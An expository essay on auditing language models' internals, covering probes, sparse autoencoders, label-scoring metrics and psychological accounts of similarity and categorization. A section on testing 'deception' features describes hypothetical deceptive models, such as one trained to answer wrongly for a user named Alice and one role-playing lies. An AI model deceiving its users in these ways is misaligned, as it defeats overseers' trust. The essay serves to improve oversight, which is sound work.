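# Whose notion of similarity should define a concept when auditing a model's internals?

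## Why testing a feature's label requires a view of similarity

A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic steps that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers used in those steps, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate steps mean. Interpretability research tries to find out. One use for it is auditing, in which an auditor looks inside a model for signs of things that its outputs might not reveal, such as deception or a hidden goal. The auditor finds numbers there, and to report anything useful, has to attach words to them and check that each word fits. That check always involves sorting examples into those the word covers and those it does not, and the sorting depends on somebody's view of which examples are similar.

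### Activations, directions, features, probes and sparse autoencoders

An *activation* is a number a network computes between its input and its output. Language models read text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer produces a list of activations for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examines a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so each token yields 512 activations there. Reading one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

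A *direction* combines neurons in fixed proportions, adding some and subtracting others. The same team found a direction that tracks Arabic script. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to it, the three largest contributions are negative, and anyone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed it.

A *feature* is a unit or direction inside a model that someone reads as standing for something, such as the Arabic-script direction. Psychologists who study similarity use "feature" for a property of the thing being judged, such as a motorcycle's having two wheels. From here on, such a property is an *attribute*, and "feature" refers only to model internals. Usage also varies within interpretability. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) uses the word for a single number in a layer's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*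 (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses it for any subspace of a model's internal representation, whether or not it has an interpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reserves it for structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A looser sense seems preferable for auditing, because a definition that includes a causal role assumes something the auditor has to test.

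To build a *probe*, a researcher starts with a concept, collects and labels examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. A probe might, for instance, learn to tell happy tweets from other tweets. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction in activation space. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only concepts that the researcher was already looking for and could define well enough to label.

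A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not. If x is the original list, z the longer one and x̂ the rebuilt version, training in one common design minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises a z with many nonzero entries, and λ sets their relative weight. Each entry of z is a *latent*. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, including the Arabic-script feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a latent that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The SAE is trained without labels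 such as "mathematics" or "spelling", and people name the latents afterwards by reading the examples.

### How a label is given and tested

Labelling usually begins with *top-activating examples*. The auditor runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and names whatever they seem to have in common. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, so in practice another language model does most of the reading and naming. The resulting name is a hypothesis that needs to be tested on new examples. Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons for distrusting it. Readers project familiar ideas on to patterns that may be unfamiliar. Annotators who saw passages from different datasets have given very different meanings to the same direction. Even an arbitrarily chosen direction often has top examples that someone can plausibly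 name.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses a fairly typical procedure. A language model receives one set of snippets on which a latent is active and an equal number on which it is inactive, and describes the concept present in the first set and absent from the second. It then decides whether the description applies to each of a new mix of active and inactive snippets. The latent counts as interpretable if these decisions match its actual activity often enough to pass a threshold. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent for the same purpose, which is not many for locating the boundary of a concept. Ten are random, two are those on which the latent is strongest, and two are sampled in proportion to activation strength.

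Researchers score the agreement in several ways, and the choice matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use an example of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. *Precision* is the share of active cases that belong to the labelled category. *Recall* is the share of the category's members on which the feature is active. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

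| Label tried | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

A label that is too narrow lowers precision, and one that is too broad lowers recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the label as predicting the feature.) A common shortcut is to show raters only the top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so a label that is too broad, such as "animal", would get a perfect score.

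*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes into account how strong an activation is as well as whether it is present. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the six activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, and the label being tested is "dog". The dog has the higher activation in seven of the eight possible pairs of a dog and a non-dog (the exception is the second dog paired with the cat), so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.88. Adding 994 pictures of furniture, all with activation zero, raises AUROC to 0.9995, although "dog" is just as wrong and precision is still 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in real networks by taking correct labels, randomly removing half the members or randomly adding enough extras to double the category,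 and checking whether each score fell. Only five of 18 metrics passed, F1 among them. AUROC failed both when the feature predicted the label and when the label predicted the feature.

The last step is to change the feature's strength and watch the output. Researchers call this steering when they use it to push a model towards some behaviour. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed value, and took the resulting text as confirmation of the label. Setting the feature to zero on Arabic text made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

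### The argument from membership to similarity

The Arabic-script feature is an unusually clear case. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Sensitivity is weaker, because the feature is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent is active instead. Bricken and colleagues could calculate all this because Unicode gives Arabic script its own blocks of characters, so a program can sort the test cases. They say that they chose such features because they are easy to analyze, and that a comparable test for text about fantasy games would be difficult to write. A test for deception would surely be even harder to write.

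For labels of that harder kind, the argument runs as follows.

1. To validate a label is to check that the feature responds to members of the labelled category and not to non-members.
2. Sorting the test cases into members and non-members needs a rule of membership.
3. Where a concept has no agreed definition, people apply the word by likeness to cases they already know, and some respects of likeness count for more than others.
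4. So a test of such a label inherits a view of similarity.

Premise 1 describes current practice well. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods, which use crowdworkers, labelled datasets, language models or generated inputs, all compare two lists: how active the feature was on each input, and whether the concept was present in that input. The second list does not come from the feature, so a person or another model has to write it.

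Anyone who decides which texts count as examples of a label follows a rule, often without stating it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the judge's instructions are to count a feature as present if the text has the feature's property "or is related to the feature's concept". A newspaper report of a fraud trial is related to deception without being deceptive. A judge following these instructions would presumably count the report as an example of deception, but an auditor looking for a lying model would not want it counted. Kim and colleagues describe the wider arrangement as self-referential because language models both write and grade the labels, with no ground truth to check against.

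The best evidence for premise 3, at least within auditing, comes from an attempt to do without it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition does not settle whether a model is deceptive if it has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, if it plays a secret service agent and assures the President that the documents are safe, or if it says it is another company's model because its instructions told it so. Smith and colleagues approach such cases partly through comparisons. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a dog may have learned only that whining at the door leads to the garden, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent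 will come to believe. The Alice model seems to them closer to the dog and the opossum than to the poker player, judged by whether the behaviour depends on the state of someone else's mind. Psychologists have competing accounts of how people make such comparisons, some based on a typical case and others on remembered individual cases.

A sceptic could reply that these are disagreements about facts, which the definition of deception would settle if we knew what the model believed and intended. This seems right for the model with the false identity. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to persuade Google's Gemini that it wasn't Qwen, a rival model, once its instructions had said it was, and they suspect that the instructions changed its belief. The reply is less convincing for role-play, where two people could agree on everything about the model's internal state and still differ over whether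 an actor's false line is a deception. Premise 3 is also disputed, since some philosophers and psychologists think that likeness is too flexible a basis for a concept and that concepts depend on background theories instead. If they are right, the conclusion should be that the test depends on somebody's theory of deception rather than their sense of likeness.

Deciding whether role-play counts as deception can change a feature's scores a lot, even though the feature itself stays the same. Suppose a test set contains eight plain lies, four role-played lies and a hundred honest transcripts, and a feature is active on six of the plain lies, all four role-played ones and nothing else. If role-play counts as deception, precision is 1, recall is 0.83 and F1 is 0.91. If it does not, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

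Scoring a feature without a label still requires a view of similarity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes to score latents directly from the passages that activate them, either by asking a judge to spot an intruder among them or by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise each passage). The judge has to decide which passages are alike, and the embedding comparison relies on a network's measure of likeness. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) is more explicit about its assumptions. Its criteria for a meaningful feature include two measures of similarity among the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. Distance in spelling is supposed to reflect what humans expect, and similarity between the model's embeddings is supposed to capture the model's perspective. Spelling is a crude stand-in for human expectation, since it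 puts "car" closer to "cat" than to "automobile", but readers can see which similarity each measure uses and object to it.

### Whether steering avoids the sorting

One might object to premise 1 that steering makes the sorting unnecessary, because the label is right if turning up the feature makes the model start deceiving people.

Steering supplies evidence that a probe cannot. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a probe that predicts refusals from one layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded there, but an earlier layer might carry something else that causes both the activations and the refusals. If refusals become more common when a researcher changes the activations, the change affected refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. But someone must still decide which outputs are refusals, and Joshi and colleagues list human annotation of outputs among the burdens of this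 kind of evidence. In the steering benchmark that Peng and colleagues review, a language model scores whether each response includes the intended concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) added a score that picked up features other methods missed, but it also needs a judge to decide how interpretable an intervention's effects are.

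An auditor can measure some effects of steering a feature without classifying the outputs, such as a rise in the probability of a particular token or the deletion of a file. An auditor who cares only about these effects doesn't need a category and can simply report that the feature causes the model to delete files. To call it a deception feature, however, the auditor must decide whether the changed outputs are deceptive, and role-played lies are as hard to classify in outputs as they were in the test set.

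### Three questions an auditor may be asking

"Is this the deception feature?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

An auditor may want to know whether the feature matches our category. The standard is then the *human category*, the set of cases that people, or some named group of people, apply the word to. Precision and recall against that set are the natural measures. Peng and colleagues call this acting on known concepts and concede that SAEs have done poorly at it. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations.

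The auditor may instead want to know what the model itself groups together. A *model grouping* is the set of inputs that a feature treats alike, and it may have no name in English. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they note that researchers have barely explored concepts that can't be described this way. Peng and colleagues think SAEs work best for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts and features as sets of inputs, and shows that finding a feature for a given concept and finding a concept for a given feature are separate tasks that need not give matching answers.

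Finally, the auditor may want to know how the feature affects the model's behaviour, which only intervention can show. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a coherent human interpretation may play no causal part in the model's later computation, so even a perfect F1 score doesn't show that the feature affects behaviour. Conversely, a direction that reliably makes a model refuse may be only one of several structures that represent refusal, or only part of one.

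Human similarity judgements enter the first of these inquiries through the test set and the last through how people read the outputs. They also enter the inquiry into the model's own groupings once someone describes a group in words. The activations alone determine which inputs belong to a group, but an auditor can do little with a bare list of inputs, and any description of the list is a label that needs testing like any other.

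## Membership as closeness to a typical case or to remembered cases

Most people can tell whether something is a weapon without being able to define the word. Two of the main psychological accounts of this ability rely on similarity. On the prototype account, people compare a new case with a *prototype*, a summary of the category's central tendency. On the exemplar account, they compare it with *exemplars*, the individual cases they remember. Auditors already use rough versions of both. One common kind of probe is mathematically a prototype classifier, and naming a feature from its top examples is much like judging by exemplars. The two methods can classify the same case differently.

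### Typicality and family resemblance

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well things fitted their idea of a category. One set of instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese as a less doggy one. *Typicality* is how good an example of a category people judge a member to be, and they can rate it reliably.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an explanation of these ratings taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had suggested that the things we call by one word may be related like members of a family, each sharing something with some of the others, with little or nothing common to all. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. An attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's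 family resemblance was the total score of its attributes. The rank correlation between this total and typicality ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. For natural categories this is only a correlation, but Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings, whose attributes they could control. Strings with more family resemblance were easier to learn and got higher typicality ratings.

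The lists contained almost nothing that could serve as a definition. In four of the six categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. That one attribute often didn't distinguish members from non-members, like "you eat it" for fruit. Typical members have far more in common with each other. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared two; for fruit the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis think this is why people insist that all members of a category have something in common even when they can't name it, since the examples that come to mind do. An auditor who tests a label on the first examples that come to mind has the same problem, because those examples share many attributes that other members lack, and a feature that tracks any one of those attributes will pass the test.

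Rosch said that her principles were not a model of how people process categories, so other psychologists supplied one. Murphy (2002), in *Theories*, describes the usual version, in which a concept is a list of weighted attributes. A case's total goes up by the weight of each attribute it shares with the list and down for mismatches, and the case counts as a member if the total passes a threshold. The contrast model is closely related. The list for dogs could include short hair with a high weight, long hair with a lower one and hairlessness with a very low one, so it doesn't describe a single ideal dog. An animal that eats meat, wears a collar and lives as a pet has three attributes on the list, but they carry little weight, so its total will be too low if it doesn't bark or look like a dog.

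### Graded membership

Typicality is different from membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but most people have no doubt that it is one. They are less sure whether some other items belong to a category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and then decide again in a second session. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them between sessions.

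If people judge membership by closeness to a prototype, the share of them who accept an item should rise steadily with its typicality. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested this on 482 of the same items and found a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was still 0.85 among the 324 items left after excluding those that nearly everyone accepted or nearly everyone rejected. However, 36 items were well off the curve, and they follow a pattern. Fewer people accepted whales and porpoises as fish than typicality predicted, which Hampton attributes to the animals' looks. Fewer also accepted orange juice as a fruit than typicality predicted, presumably because people associate the two. More people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit than typicality predicted.

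These exceptions are few, but they matter for auditing because appearance and underlying nature suggest different answers in them, and an auditor often wants to know which of the two a feature follows. Typicality ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether a case belongs. Where people split, as they did over bookends, it seems better to record the split than to force a yes or no, since otherwise the audit will penalize a feature for disagreeing with an arbitrary label.

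A test set built from subcategories can also include cases that people reject. Hampton found that people accept Big Ben as a clock and clocks as furniture, but deny that Big Ben is furniture. Murphy attributes this to a change in the basis of likeness. Big Ben is like other clocks because it tells the time, and clocks are like furniture because people put them in their homes. An auditor who fills the category "furniture" with every kind of clock will therefore include Big Ben.

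### Choosing the nearer of two means

The simplest mathematical version of the prototype account uses averages. Suppose each case is a list of numbers x, the average of the known members is m₁ and the average of the known non-members is m₀. The classifier calls x a member if it is closer to m₁ than to m₀:

|x − m₁|² < |x − m₀|²

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2m₁·x + |m₁|² < |x|² − 2m₀·x + |m₀|²

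The |x|² terms cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

(m₁ − m₀)·x > (|m₁|² − |m₀|²)/2

The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the right side is a constant, so the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. It lies halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. If m₁ is (4, 2) and m₀ is (2, 0), the rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂ > 8. The case (3, 2) scores 10, so it is a member, and it is closer to m₁ (distance 1) than to m₀ (distance about 2.2).

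A *difference-of-means probe* applies this rule to a model's activations. The researcher averages the activations separately for labelled members and non-members, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. With the threshold above, the probe is exactly a prototype classifier. Another threshold shifts the boundary without tilting it. Other linear probes choose the direction differently, but they still add up separate contributions from each activation. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, call models that add up evidence in this way "independent cue models", and prototype theory is one of them.

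The rule depends as much on the mean of the non-members, m₀, as on the mean of the members. If a researcher replaces honest recipes with honest legal arguments as the non-members, m₀ changes and so does the direction of a "deception" probe, although nobody's idea of deception has changed. The means also leave out information about spread. Murphy points out that dogs vary much more than cats, and a single best example of each would not show this. The nearest-mean rule puts the boundary halfway between the two means regardless of this difference.

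The score also keeps rising beyond the mean. In the example, m₁ itself scores 12, while the case (8, 6), which is far from both means, scores 28. The inputs that score highest on such a probe may therefore be caricatures that exaggerate whatever separates members from non-members, and they would mislead someone looking for the typical member. Human judgements of typicality can also favour extremes. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that people rate the most effective weapons as more typical than average ones. Still, the risk of caricature is a reason to read examples from the middle of the range as well as from the top.

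In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats cases as points in a space of qualities, such as hue and brightness, and argues that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of it. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also lies inside it. If two shades are both red, any shade between them should be red too. Nearest-mean categories are convex under ordinary straight-line distance, because each boundary is flat, each side of a flat boundary is convex, and the overlap of convex regions is convex.

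A useful test of convexity is to take two agreed members and check whether people also accept the cases in between. But the result depends on the qualities used to define the space, so a defender can blame a failure on the choice of space. Applying the test to the activations themselves also doesn't help an auditor check whether a linear probe's label is right, because the probe marks out a convex region of activation space whatever concept it was meant to detect.

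### Comparison with remembered cases

The exemplar account uses remembered cases instead of a summary. Medin and Schaffer's *context model* compares a new case with each remembered one, attribute by attribute. Each match contributes a factor of 1, and each mismatch contributes a factor between 0 and 1, which is lower if the difference is large or if people are attending to that attribute. The similarity of the two cases is the product of these factors. The model then adds up the new case's similarities to all the remembered members of each category. The probability that a person chooses a category is that category's sum divided by the total for all categories.

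Multiplying lets a few close matches outweigh many moderate ones. Murphy imagines an animal that is almost identical to two remembered dogs, so its total similarity to them is nearly 2. It differs from each of 25 remembered possums on three attributes, and each difference contributes a factor of 0.25. Its similarity to one possum is therefore 0.25³, or about 0.016, and the total for all 25 is only 0.39. Multiplying also lets a single difference be decisive. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but as Medin and Schaffer point out, nobody is tempted to call it one. A factor near zero for not being alive is enough to produce this judgement, even though the model has no definition of "human".

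Medin and Schaffer illustrate the model with six figures that vary in colour, shape, size and position, with each attribute coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001. Category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. On every attribute, two of the three A's have a 1 and two of the three B's have a 0, so the prototypes are 1111 and 0000.

No weighted sum can separate these categories. Suppose one could, with every A scoring above some threshold and every B below it. The scores of 1110 and 0001, both As, add up to the sum of all four weights, so that sum must be more than twice the threshold. But the scores of 0011 and 1100, both Bs, add up to the same sum, so it must also be less than twice the threshold. This is a contradiction, so every linear probe would misclassify at least one of the six.

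With every mismatch factor set at 0.3, the context model puts each of the six figures in its own category with a probability of at least 62%. This is weak evidence for the model, because each figure perfectly matches the memory of itself. A new figure, 0101, is a better illustration. It shares two attributes with each prototype, so a prototype model with equal weights would favor neither category. The context model assigns it to A with a probability of 61%, because it differs from the remembered A figure 0001 in only one attribute.

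### The generalized context model

Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to attributes that come in degrees. His *generalized context model* has three steps. The distance between a new case i and a remembered case j is

d(i, j) = (Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

where xᵢₘ is the value of case i on attribute m and wₘ is the *attention weight* of that attribute. With r = 2 this is straight-line distance, and with r = 1 it is the sum of the differences on each attribute. Distance is then converted into similarity:

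s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

Here c is the *sensitivity*, which determines how fast similarity falls with distance. Finally, the probability of choosing category J is its share of the total similarity:

P(J | i) = (sum of s(i, j) over remembered members of J) ÷ (sum of s(i, k) over all remembered cases)

When r = 1, this similarity is the product of one factor per attribute, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Nosofsky (1988) explains in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that the original multiplication rule is therefore a special case.

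A made-up example shows how much the settings matter. Suppose someone is deciding whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, and remembers two fruits and two vegetables. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tomato's sweetness is 0.3 and its seediness is 0.9. Both attention weights are 0.5, r is 1 and c is 5.

| Remembered food | Category | Sweetness | Seediness | Distance from tomato | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
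| orange | fruit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.223 |
| apple | fruit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.135 |
| carrot | vegetable | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| spinach | vegetable | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.064 |

The fruits have a total similarity of 0.358 and the vegetables 0.146, so the probability of "fruit" is 0.358 ÷ 0.504, or 71%. A cook who cares much more about sweetness might give it a weight of 0.9 and seediness 0.1, which lowers the probability to 22% even though the tomato and the remembered foods are the same. The probability also depends on the sensitivity, c. With the original weights, lowering c to 1 makes all four foods count almost equally and gives 54%, while raising it to 20 makes the result depend almost entirely on the orange and gives 98%.

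Researchers normally estimate the weights and the sensitivity from people's answers. An auditor rarely has such data, but anyone who judges a test case "close enough" to known members is setting the same quantities by intuition. Two auditors with the same examples could disagree about a borderline case because they attend to different attributes, without either being wrong about the facts.

### Naming a feature from its top examples

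When an auditor names a feature from its top-activating passages, the passages serve as remembered cases. The comparison is loose, since the auditor ends up with a word or phrase that summarizes them. But on the exemplar account, the name should depend on which passages the auditor happens to see.

If the same person also remembers a cucumber, with a sweetness of 0.2 and a seediness of 0.8, the cucumber's similarity to the tomato is 0.607, which is more than that of the other four foods combined. The probability of "fruit" for the tomato then drops from 71% to 32%. This effect could explain why annotators who saw different datasets disagree.

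Repeating an example can also make it seem more typical. Nosofsky taught people to sort colour patches into two categories and showed one patch five times as often as the others. Afterwards they rated that patch, and colours close to it, as more typical of the category. This effect may not depend on people taking the repeated patch for several different objects. Murphy reports a later experiment by Barsalou, Huttenlocher and Lamberts that varied whether people believed they were seeing one object many times or many objects once each. Under most conditions this belief made almost no difference to the concept they formed. Text from the web contains many near-copies, such as cookie notices and software licences. If 15 of a feature's top 20 passages are versions of one cookie notice, a reader may label the feature as being about cookies even if they know the passages are duplicates. Removing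 duplicates before anyone reads the list seems safer than relying on readers to discount them.

Top examples also omit the non-members that exemplar models require. In these models, the probability that an item belongs to a category is its total similarity to remembered members divided by its total similarity to remembered members and non-members combined. A labeller who has seen only passages that activate a feature cannot make this comparison, and so cannot tell where the category stops. Procedures that also show inactive passages are better in this respect, provided that some of those passages are near misses.

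### The dispute between the two accounts

Some early findings seemed to favour prototypes. Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on distorted versions of a dot pattern without ever showing them the original. People often classified the original better than other new patterns. After a week, they did much worse on the patterns they had studied but hardly any worse on the original. It seems as if people had stored a summary that outlasted their individual memories. Medin and Schaffer showed that exemplars could also explain this result. The original is close to many of the studied patterns, so its total similarity to them is high even if nobody has stored it. Forgetting blurs each memory, so a studied pattern no longer matches its own memory perfectly, but this affects the original much less. Hintzman and Ludlam confirmed in simulations that an exemplar model behaves this way.

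To test the two accounts against each other, researchers needed categories for which the accounts make different predictions. The most popular design, the 5-4 structure, comes from Medin and Schaffer, and psychologists have used it in at least 30 studies, with materials ranging from yearbook photographs to drawings of rocket ships. Category A has five members (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and category B has four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). A straight boundary can separate the two categories, so researchers compare the accounts by looking at which items people find easy.

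The critical items are 1110 and 1010. The prototype of A is 1111, so 1110 has three of its attributes and 1010 has two. The two items differ only on the second attribute, where a 1 is evidence for A, so no sensible choice of weights can make a prototype model favour 1010. In an exemplar model, the neighbours matter more. The item 1010 is one attribute away from two other A's and at least two away from every B, while 1110 is one attribute away from one other A and two B's. With a mismatch factor of 0.3, the context model puts 1010 in A with probability 85% and 1110 with probability 71%. Medin and Schaffer's participants found 1010 easier, and across four experiments the context model fitted the results better than its additive rivals.

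David Smith and Paul Minda disputed this in a 2000 review of 30 sets of results from the 5-4 structure. They argued that people can simply memorise nine items, and that a prototype model with some added memory for the training items fits about as well as an exemplar model. In earlier experiments with larger categories of nonsense words, they had found that a prototype model did better early in learning and an exemplar model did better later. Murphy reports that they also objected that the generalized context model has enough adjustable parameters to fit data that a prototype model would predict exactly. Critics particularly dislike the parameter gamma, a power to which the model raises each category's total similarity. A higher gamma makes the model's answers more decisive. With gamma at 3, the model's probability of classifying the original tomato as a fruit rises from 71% to 94%.

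Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had mixed up how people store a category with how consistently they choose the likelier answer. With gamma included, the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results. In experiments that included new items, it also predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did. This last result seems the most relevant to auditing, because people can memorise the items they trained on, and an auditor wants to know how a category extends to cases nobody has labelled yet.

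Findings from artificial categories may not apply well to words like "fruit". Verbeemen, Storms and Verguts (2004), in *Similarity and Taxonomy in Categorization*, compared the exemplar and prototype accounts on pictures of 79 familiar fruits and vegetables and 30 exotic ones. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. For the familiar foods, when similarity was measured as distance in a space, the exemplar model did much better, scoring 719 against the prototype model's 826. When similarity was taken from a branching tree of shared and distinctive attributes, both models improved and the prototype model was slightly ahead, at 660 against 670. So which account did better depended partly on how the researchers chose to measure similarity.

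The two views are also less opposed than the dispute suggests. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that the context model is a special case of a model in which each category has several prototypes, one for each cluster of cases. If every cluster contains a single case, the prototypes are the remembered cases themselves. An auditor could find out how many clusters each label has, which would be more useful than waiting for the dispute to be settled.

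### Odd numbers and pet fish

Some categories do have definitions, and people still rate some members as better examples than others. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how typical different odd numbers were. People rated 3 as a better example than 447, even though they agreed that a number cannot be more or less odd. Graded typicality ratings therefore don't show that membership is graded.

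Neither account handles odd numbers well unless someone supplies the right attribute. Judged by size, the nearest neighbours of 447 are 446 and 448, which are both even. An exemplar model could get the right answer by putting all its attention on the remainder after division by 2, but that attribute is just the definition of oddness. Hampton accepts this limit and places concepts such as "prime number" outside prototype theory, but maintains that most everyday concepts are within it. In an audit, when a label has a definition that a program can check, as with Arabic script, the definition should decide membership. Typicality is still useful for choosing test cases, because a feature that detects 3, 5 and 7 but misses 447 has not captured oddness.

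Combined concepts such as "pet fish" raise a different problem. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a good example of a pet fish, although it is not a very good example of a pet or of a fish. A natural way to combine two graded categories is to give each case the lower of its two grades, but then a guppy could never be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet. Simple rules like this one therefore can't derive the prototype of "pet fish" from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". The exemplar account can easily explain the judgment if people remember some pet fish to compare the guppy with, but that explanation isn't available for a combination nobody has come across.

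Feature labels are often combinations of this sort. For example, a typical case of "refusal to give medical advice" might be a suggestion to see a doctor, which is neither a typical refusal nor typical medical advice. An auditor who built the test set by intersecting a list of typical refusals with a list of typical medical answers could miss most of the real cases, so compound labels need examples collected specifically for them.

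### What to put in the test set

On the prototype account, the central cases are the most informative. The auditor should check that the feature responds to clear members, does not respond to clear members of the nearest rival category, and responds more weakly as cases become less typical. This test takes relatively little work, and people agree about central cases. It is adequate if the category is a single cluster.

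On the exemplar account, a feature should cover every kind of member. Suppose a test set has 100 members, 90 of one kind and ten of a very different kind. A feature that is active on all of the 90 and none of the ten has a recall of 0.90, which looks good, but its recall on the second kind is zero. Reporting recall separately for each kind would expose this, as would including non-members that closely resemble the unusual members.

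Coverage seems the better default for labels without a definition, since a test set that covers the scattered cases can also include the central ones, while a set built only from central cases would miss the rest. Coverage takes more work, and it tests only the kinds of case that somebody has thought of. If one latent fails on the scattered cases, the model may still have the category. No single direction can separate Medin and Schaffer's six figures, but two detectors together can, one active when colour, shape and size are all 1 and the other when position is 1 and the rest are 0. A model might likewise cover a human category with several latents, as happened with the Arabic prefix "al-". Before concluding that the model lacks the category, an auditor should check whether other latents are active on the cases that the first one missed.

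## Similarity as shared and distinctive attributes

The nearest-mean rule and the generalized context model both treat similarity as closeness in a space. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that this approach suits colours and tones better than faces, countries or personalities, which people seem to compare attribute by attribute. His argument matters for auditing because the usual ways of comparing a model's activations are also geometric.

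### Three axioms of distance

Any measure of distance δ must satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. Nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself, and everything is at distance zero from itself.
- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). A detour through b is never shorter than going directly from a to c.

Tversky gave evidence against all three axioms, but its strength varies widely. Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. But when people are shown two identical stimuli, they answer "same" more often for some stimuli than for others, and in some recognition experiments they mistake an object for another more often than they identify it correctly. These results count against minimality only if the chance of confusing two things measures their similarity.

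Tversky argued against the triangle inequality by example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Ratings alone can't refute the inequality, however. It requires the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia to be no greater than the sum of the other two. Adding a constant to every rated dissimilarity adds it twice to that sum and only once to the Jamaica-Russia dissimilarity, so a large enough constant always makes the inequality true. A defender of distance models could also say that people attend to location when comparing Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when comparing Cuba with Russia, so the attention weights change between comparisons.

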